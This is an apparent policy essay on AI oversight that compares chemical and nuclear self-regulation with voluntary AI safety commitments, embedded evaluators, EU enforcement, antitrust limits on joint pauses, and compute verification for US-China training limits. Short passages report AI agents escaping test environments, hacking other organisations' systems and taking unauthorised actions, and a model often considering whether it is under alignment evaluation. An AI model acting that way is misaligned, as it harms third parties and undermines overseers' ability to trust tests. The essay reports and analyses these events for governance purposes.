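In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The disaster hurt the whole chemical industry's reputation, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main US trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each chose its own pollution targets and reported on its own progress. The association could expel members that ignored the rules, but it never did so through the 1990s.

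King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used emissions data that US law required companies to publish. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated whether each of 3,606 plants polluted more than expected for its size and products. Plants owned by Responsible Care members were dirtier than average from the start. From 1990 to 1996 they improved no faster than other companies' plants, and in some estimates more slowly. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years of data, so a member could have truthfully reported a large reduction and credited the program with it.

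Later work with more years of data makes the programme look worse on pollution. After trying to correct for companies choosing whether to join, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimate in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* that members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxic pollution than they would have outside the programme. King and Lenox suspect that some dirty companies joined because membership made them harder to tell from clean ones.

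Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership did reduce accidents, by 69 per cent or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second method gives a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, whereas its neighbours breathe most of its routine emissions. Self-interest may therefore explain why the programme reduced accidents but not emissions.

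Members also got some of the protection they wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began.

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to hire outside certifiers, but this seems to have made little difference. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' emissions fell no faster relative to those of other companies. This suggests that audits alone may not discipline AI companies, because someone still has to make a company fix the problems an auditor finds.

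### Why nuclear operators listened to their peers

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within a year, the US nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects their plants. As of 2010, teams of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other operators, visited each site every two years. At a private annual meeting, INPO's president told the operators' chief executives how every plant had scored on a scale from 1 to 5. An executive whose plant had scored a 4 had to explain the score to the others at the meeting.

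In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged this self-regulation a surprising success. The operators were hostages in the sense that a serious accident at any plant could have ruined all of them. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer after the 1980s, and workers' exposure to radiation fell sharply.

But INPO had more than peer pressure to rely on. The operators' mutual insurer charged higher premiums for plants with poor grades, and would probably have stopped covering an operator that left INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal regulator, could also close a plant.

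These pressures worked together at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where peer review found serious problems but could not solve them alone. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported problems that included staff asleep on the job. They sent letters and came back for more inspections, but the operator did not do enough. In 1987, more than two years after the first report, the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut. An INPO panel then condemned the operator's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

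King and Lenox compare the two schemes and note that INPO also had fewer members, and that government regulation limited competition among those members. They quote Rees, who called the federal regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King later took a similar view, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and usually on outside checks too. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient" in slides for a Stanford talk.

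The evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The federal regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and it may deserve most of the credit. INPO and the regulator still work closely together, and they jointly wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

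Like the nuclear operators, frontier developers are few, and a disaster at one could bring harsh regulation on all of them. But they compete much harder, and no shared insurer bases their premiums on safety.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. Apple joined them in 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores each company on the public evidence it had provided by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

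The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail, so the zeros do not prove that the weights were unprotected. Some signatories hardly developed models of their own, so the commitment barely applied to them. The high scores are hard to interpret too, because OpenAI might have tested its models and published safety reports even if it had promised nothing. In that case, the commitment was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

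In the more demanding Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, and others joined later. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise by the February 2025 deadline.

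Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded them against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

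The frameworks' wording matters more than their scores. Many say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide. Such a promise is hard to break. Several also measure risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without violating their own frameworks.

Some companies then weakened their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also records that companies that had banned military uses of their models reversed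 those bans. The institute campaigns for slower AI development and is not neutral, but Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that companies had weakened without a clear explanation.

Despite their weaker promises, the companies still sometimes paused training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks. One of the incidents behind Anthropic's pause happened while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the model Claude Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions.

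No regulator ordered these pauses, and the companies gave something up by making them. They are evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes hold back when its own work alarms it. They are little evidence that it would defer to an overseer, because each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again. An overseer would matter most if it wanted a pause to continue after the company was ready to resume.

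### Who signed the EU's code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, explains how a company can show that it is complying. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law applies whether or not a company signs. A company that doesn't sign has to show its compliance in some other way and can expect more questions.

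OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and rejected the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer signed.

Meta signed the White House and Seoul commitments but refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where its signature would have given a regulator something specific to check. This fits the view that companies sign easily when a promise has few consequences. But the code also covers copyright, which the earlier commitments did not, and Meta may have objected mainly to that. Most of its rivals signed the code, perhaps because they thought it was the easiest way to comply with a law that applied to them either way.

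### Government testers

Companies have gradually become more willing to let governments test models before release. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several agreed in principle. Politico reported the following April that the UK's institute was still struggling to get early access to most of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI then gave it access to new models, and in August 2024 both signed agreements with its American counterpart. Since Washington's order against Fable 5, companies may also be cooperating with voluntary American testing out of fear.

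The UK institute is a better test of voluntary cooperation, because Britain has much less power over American developers. The institute cannot delay a release in California, yet companies keep sending it models. The companies get free work from skilled testers, and some may value the institute's judgement for its own sake.

Even when a company cooperates fully, access to its model could give the UK institute a misleading picture, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently outside the test. The institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

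### Assessors inside the labs

In autumn 2026, some assessors moved from testing finished models to working inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees have. It compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

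METR soon criticised its host. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. In its review, published on 20 October, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

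METR also wrote that examples missing from the public version had led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This kind of statement is a useful way to limit the damage from redactions, because it told readers that the missing examples existed and that they suggested weaker monitoring. If a company could remove that statement too, nobody outside would know that anything important was missing.

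OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, since a warning that arrives a month after a release is too late to affect that decision.

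Comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its power. An examiner who finds a problem can report it to a regulator that can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR can go to the company's managers and then to the public. That may be enough when a company cares about its reputation, and Anthropic had good reason to care because it was preparing to sell shares. But the companies invited these assessors and presumably could stop inviting them. An assessor that wants to keep its access may hesitate to publish its harshest criticism, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

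### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

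The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied to it. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company has to protect secrets such as model weights, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing something useful. Whoever is right, seeing three people lose their jobs could make their colleagues more careful about what they tell an assessor.

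The dispute shows that, under a private arrangement, OpenAI decides what an employee may disclose when it and METR disagree. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to public authorities, but METR is not one. An oversight body with a legal mandate could have a right to interview staff in confidence, and a court rather than the employer could settle disputes about that right.

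### What a binding law can reach

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers. A company that breaks the Act can therefore lose access to customers in 27 countries, which is a more serious risk than the embarrassment it faced for breaking its Seoul promise.

The first cases may be formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Commission plans to open as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on the 4th. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models.

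Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the strongest AI law in force would apply to a model when it goes on sale but not when it causes damage during development. The companies also volunteered much of the information that led to the Commission's interest. Other companies may disclose less if they expect disclosure to trigger an investigation they could avoid by staying silent, unless the law also punishes concealment.

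SB 53 gives companies a related reason to make vague promises. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it is still unclear what would count as a violation. If one company promises to stop training within 24 hours if a model passes a dangerous threshold, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures", the state can easily enforce only the first promise. A $1 million fine is just 0.002 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but lawyers will still prefer the second wording. A law that enforces companies' own promises works better if it also sets a minimum for what they must promise.

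It is too early to say whether binding law has changed how frontier developers behave, because the Commission has not yet fined anyone or barred a model from the market. The best evidence so far is that most of them signed the code a year before the Commission could do either.

### A standards body of the labs' own

Demis Hassabis based his plan for an American standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. Industry funding would pay for top researchers and the computing power for large tests. The body's reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States, according to Axios.

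OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government support, and hope to launch it by early 2027. OpenAI's Chris Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on 9 September that the company would work on industry standards "with or without government support". The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites an account in The Information that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce any of this.

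Without the government, the plan lacks most of what makes brokers obey FINRA. US law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA. FINRA can fine members and bar people from the industry, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. A developer in a dispute with the Standards Authority could apparently leave and continue its business, which a broker in a dispute with FINRA cannot simply do.

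| Overseer | Position in early December 2026 | Strongest step against a company |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | At work since October | Publish criticism, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreements announced in November | Publish criticism, after redactions and possible delay |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for early 2027 at the latest | Not announced |
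| Hassabis's proposed body | Proposal | Eventually, keep a model off the US market |
| Amodei's proposed agency | Proposal | Block a release from its first day |
| European Commission | Powers in force since August | Fine the company or restrict its access to the EU market |

The Standards Authority would start with a different membership problem from Responsible Care, which attracted companies with something to hide. The three companies planning the new body had the three best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which received failing grades, are not among the founders. The companies that most need outside standards may stay away, and the founders might then feel that strict rules put them at a disadvantage.

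The plan also faces the familiar charge of regulatory capture. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

OpenAI says industry standards would complement mandatory ones. Lehane asks Congress for binding national rules on the few best-funded labs and says AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He also lists independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI supports, though Alex Bores has accused the company of lobbying against them. In the same article, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support. The change may be sincere, since Lehane attributes it to a recent jump in capabilities, but it also came after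 the bills had passed the legislature, when opposing them would have achieved less.

Dario Amodei's federal agency would skip the voluntary stage. It could stop a launch without the developer's goodwill, although it would still need engineers' help to find out what a model could do. Hassabis's plan would be easier to start and would give the body time to build expertise before it had to make an unpopular decision. The INPO record supports his plan only if companies believe that the compulsory stage is coming, and the failed executive order gives them some reason to doubt that.

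### Why rivals cannot simply agree to stop

Even if the Standards Authority worked well, American competition law might stop its members from using it to pause together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, but they condemn some kinds without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has this form, because rival companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

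Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not accept safety as an excuse. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on "the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition is good for people. An AI company could reply that a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought its products. Felstead thinks a court might be sympathetic to that, but a company's lawyers could not be sure of it. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

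The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each lab decides for itself to stop after a model fails a safety test, there is little risk because there is no agreement. A middle option is for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and tells everyone when to stop. That is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. A formal pact carries the most risk. The features that would let rivals trust it, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Lehane calls for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop", which is the part of a standards body's work that is hardest to do legally.

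The chemical industry had a similar difficulty with Responsible Care, its self-regulation program. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement, which is one reason the program lacked strong penalties.

New guidance from the US competition authorities would help, though it would not bind the state attorneys general. The authorities have opened an inquiry into how they treat collaboration between competitors, and several submissions ask them to protect work on safety. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model passes a specified threshold, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. An order from an international body could work the same way if American law made it binding on each company separately.

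A mandate would also reach developers that refused to join a voluntary pact, and could carry penalties a trade association would not dare impose. Felstead wrote in June that nothing suggested such a law was imminent. By September, Lehane could point to several serious proposals being developed in Congress. None of them could order a Chinese developer to stop, so Washington would still want some assurance that Beijing had given its companies the same order.

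## Whether the nuclear, trade and aviation records carry over to AI

An American order to stop training would reassure Beijing only if Beijing could tell that American companies had obeyed it, and Washington would have the same worry about Chinese companies. Suppose the two governments agree to limit the training of any model to 10²⁷ computing operations, and one of them secretly lets a company exceed the limit. If an AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, reaching the limit takes about 278 million chip-hours. A company with 100,000 chips would need 116 days, and one with 10,000 chips would need more than three years. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest the scale of computing that inspectors would have to detect.

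### A centrifuge, a tariff, an airliner and a training run

The secret run has something in common with the violations that the IAEA, the WTO and ICAO deal with, but it also differs from each of them in ways that affect why anyone would comply:

| | Secret uranium enrichment | Illegal tariff | Neglected airline safety | Secret training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How visible is it? | Plants can stay hidden, but uranium leaves traces | Every importer who pays it knows | Auditors and airport inspectors see much of it | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside is not |
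| What does the violator gain, and how fast? | Material for a bomb, in months or years | Protection for an industry while the tariff lasts | Lower costs | Perhaps a decisive lead, in months |
| Would an accident harm others? | Yes, mainly neighbours | No | Yes, passengers from many countries | Possibly everyone |
| Who has to agree? | Nearly every state that could build a bomb | The two sides in each dispute | A rich market can act alone | At first, mainly the United States and China |
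| Could inspectors learn valuable secrets? | Centrifuge designs and places to bomb | Hardly any | Few | Model weights and training methods |

The WTO has never needed inspectors to find tariffs, because the companies that pay them complain. A forbidden AI training run is more like secret uranium enrichment. In Iraq, inspectors correctly accounted for the declared nuclear material for years but missed an entire weapons programme. However, IAEA inspectors can test samples for traces of uranium, while a data centre training a forbidden model may look from outside much like one running models for customers.

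The slow pace of these bodies is a bigger problem. A country that lost a WTO case had an average of 335 days after the ruling to change its policy, long enough for a company to finish nearly three forbidden training runs. The IAEA's Board took until 2025 to make a formal finding about Iranian failures that it dated to 2019. An AI body this slow would not act until long after the model was finished.

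The violation would also be hard to undo. Iran shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad under the 2015 deal, and inspectors could confirm that it had gone. A trained model is a file, and nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy. A later penalty might still deter the next violator, but it would not return things to how they were before the run. Catching a run early is therefore much more important than punishing it severely.

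Aviation offers a better precedent than nuclear control for keeping rules up to date. Eight kilograms of plutonium will always be roughly enough for a bomb, but AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years, well below the limit, so the limit would have to fall too. ICAO regularly revises its standards, but a revision usually takes two years and governments can opt out. An AI body would have to work faster and could not allow opt-outs.

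The danger to other countries makes a stronger case for oversight in AI than in trade, where one country's tariff poses no physical threat. If the secretly trained model escaped its developers' control, it could harm both the country that broke the limit and the one that kept it. A similar shared danger led American nuclear operators to police one another, but they had seen Three Mile Island, and airlines see crashes every year. Governments have no comparable AI catastrophe to learn from, so they can more easily disagree about the danger.

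The small number of parties also helps. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a deal between them could cover most of the problem without needing all 193 UN member states to sign. But no outside party would be strong enough to enforce the deal, so the main penalty for cheating would be the other side's response.

The greater risk from leaked secrets may be the hardest difference between nuclear and AI inspections to overcome. Brazil hid parts of its centrifuges from inspectors in 2004, and Iran fears that inspection reports will help its enemies choose targets. An inspector who stole a centrifuge design would still have to build a plant, but a stolen AI model would work immediately on suitable chips. Rival governments are unlikely to admit inspectors they think work for each other, whatever they gain from the agreement.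 Whether governments see the oversight body as legitimate may therefore matter more for getting inspectors admitted than for making developers obey their orders.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into four questions. Did a state produce its declared models as it claims? Do those models have the properties the rules require? Has the state accounted for all the computing in its known data centres? Does it have hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it could use for a violation? An honest answer to either of the last two would reveal the secret run.

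*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes finding hidden computing power mainly by tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record new chips at the factory and then check that they stayed where their owners had declared them. Chips that already exist would require declarations and visits. Export controls make this easier by reducing the number of governments that have to take part, which is an argument for the controls even if nobody uses them as a threat.

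Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use a form of bookkeeping called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can:

*unexplained chip-hours* = number of chips × hours − verified chip-hours.

A data centre with 100,000 chips can supply 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors verify 70 per cent of them, 263 million remain unexplained, which is slightly too few for the forbidden run. But a country with a million such chips has 8.76 billion. If it could combine the unexplained hours from all its sites, inspectors would have to verify about 97 per cent to rule out a violation. The IAEA has a similar problem with measurement errors in large plutonium plants.

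Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues describe these main ways of doing the checking:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Usable now if the state grants access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | What employees know about undeclared work | Usable now, with uncertain results |
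| National intelligence | Signs of a hidden site or project | In use, but hard for others to check |
| Chips that report their location | A chip is in roughly the declared place | Needs more secure hardware |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | The chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Repeating samples of declared work | The chips did the work in the register | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
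| Power meters and other sensors | How much computing a site did in total | Needs research and new equipment |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | The chips did only what the operator declared | Needs research and new equipment |
| Chips that record their own use | What each chip did, in the most detail | Some features exist, but are not secure enough |

The simplest method is to send people to count the chips and install cameras. Interviews and whistleblower programmes also need no new technology. A run on 100,000 chips would probably involve many engineers, and one of them might report it. But Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well these programmes work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer in a state project would also risk far more than her job by reporting a violation.

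Location reporting measures how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request cannot have come from more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Combining measurements from several servers can narrow the area. Inspectors learn roughly where the chip is without entering the building or seeing what the chip is doing.

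Limits on data flow are attractive for a similar reason. An operator might connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. Each group could run a finished model for customers, but the groups could not exchange enough data to train a large one efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could check this by visiting and monitoring the equipment, without access to anyone's code.

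Inspectors could verify the register itself by repeating a sample of the declared work and checking whether they got the same result. They would have to do this somewhere that neither government thought the other could spy on. Baker and colleagues list building small, jointly secured data centres for this purpose among the tasks still to be done. Inspectors could then use sensors to check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing at the inspected site.

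Hardware that reports its own use could reveal the most. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that could save records of the chip's memory for checking or control which other chips it works with. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Features built into the chips could leave even less room for error, but a government would have to trust the supplier, and China might not believe reports about American behaviour from a chip designed in California.

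Most of the verification methods that governments could use now require foreigners to enter data centres or question staff, which a government guarding its secrets will resist. Many of the methods that would let inspectors check a narrow question without learning much else need years of work. Scher and Thiergart still think inspectors could verify many agreements soon if governments wanted it badly enough, since physical access can often substitute for missing technology. That is a demanding condition, because the IAEA's experience suggests that access is the first thing governments withdraw when relations get worse.

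Baker and colleagues hope that using several methods will reduce the dependence on any one. Three independent methods that each had a 60 per cent chance of catching the run would all miss it only 6.4 per cent of the time. But interviews and whistleblower programmes both depend on the same employees being willing to talk, so together they provide less assurance than this arithmetic suggests. Baker and colleagues based their conclusions on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, with no full-scale trial to draw on. They acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the technologies.

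Scher and Thiergart suggest a useful rule from nuclear inspection, that an agreement could treat a state's refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Inspectors refused entry to a data centre would then not have to prove what was happening inside. Inspectors might still struggle to show that a permitted model was safe. Scher and Thiergart chose the size of a training run as an example partly because nobody yet knows how to define a dangerous model precisely enough to check for one.

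### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September 2026, China and the United States, the two governments that would matter most to a training limit, began discussing AI in their trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first AI dialogue within those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists two results on AI: a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

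The White House announced much the same, but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Neither side committed to limiting a model or admitting inspectors. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the leaders finished the summit without a formal AI agreement.

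Some Chinese commentators wanted the November exchange to fill these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the governments first had to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, so its list may reflect official thinking, but it is not a government proposal.

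The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more modest expectations, saying in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would help prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

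Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said this meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026), mentions neither this agreement nor the incident channel. It reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence".

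The military commitment is probably shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, because neither government is known to want software to start a major operation by itself. It is also hard to verify, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or approved what a machine recommended. It may still be useful if it leads the two militaries to compare procedures. But it is irrelevant to limits on training runs, because a run can exceed a limit no matter how many humans are involved.

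It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. A caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri that Caixin published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, describes the next session only as scheduled for that month. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the larger disputes the leaders left unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne.

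Even a fully working incident channel would not detect a secret training run, because it relies on governments to report their own accidents. If the resulting model escaped, the violator could also have a reason to stay silent, since warning the other side would mean admitting that the model existed. A future agreement might promise a smaller penalty to a government that reports an escape promptly, even if the report reveals a violation. This would resemble protecting engineers from fines when they report flaws, and it would carry the same risk that some people would break the rule and confess later.

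### Whether fear of losing control is enough

A government would use the incident channel only if it feared an accident more than it feared telling its rival about one. Fear of an accident might also make a training limit an assurance problem, in which each government wants to hold back as long as the other does. Baker and colleagues argue that extreme shared risks can lead even rivals to cooperate, citing how quickly states cooperated after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They also report that both American and Chinese lawmakers have retreated from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. One would expect this retreat whether both sides preferred restraint but could not check on each other, or both simply wanted to win.

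If the governments do face an assurance problem, inspectors may not have to be very good. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing fears the technology enough to keep the limit without any inspection. If Beijing does not fear it that much, inspection deters it from cheating with probability *v*. The overall chance that Beijing keeps the limit is

*q* = 0.3 + 0.7 × *v*.

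With the earlier payoffs for the assurance problem (3 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone), Washington holds back if *q*, the probability that the other side holds back, is above one half. Inspection therefore has to deter only about 29 per cent of the cheating that would otherwise occur.

The result changes if being cheated would be a disaster. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, Washington has to be about 92 per cent sure that Beijing will hold back before it does so itself, and *v* has to exceed 88 per cent. If the chance of catching the run is also the chance of deterring it, two independent methods that each catch 60 per cent of violations would not be enough, because together they would catch only 84 per cent. Three would catch about 94 per cent, which is enough. The faster a secret lead could become decisive, the better the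 inspection an agreement needs. A government that expects AI systems to start improving themselves soon will demand nearly perfect verification and have little time to build it.

The argument against treating this as an assurance problem is that the governments may fear each other more than the technology. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Anyone who believes this will think that slowing American labs weakens that defence. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

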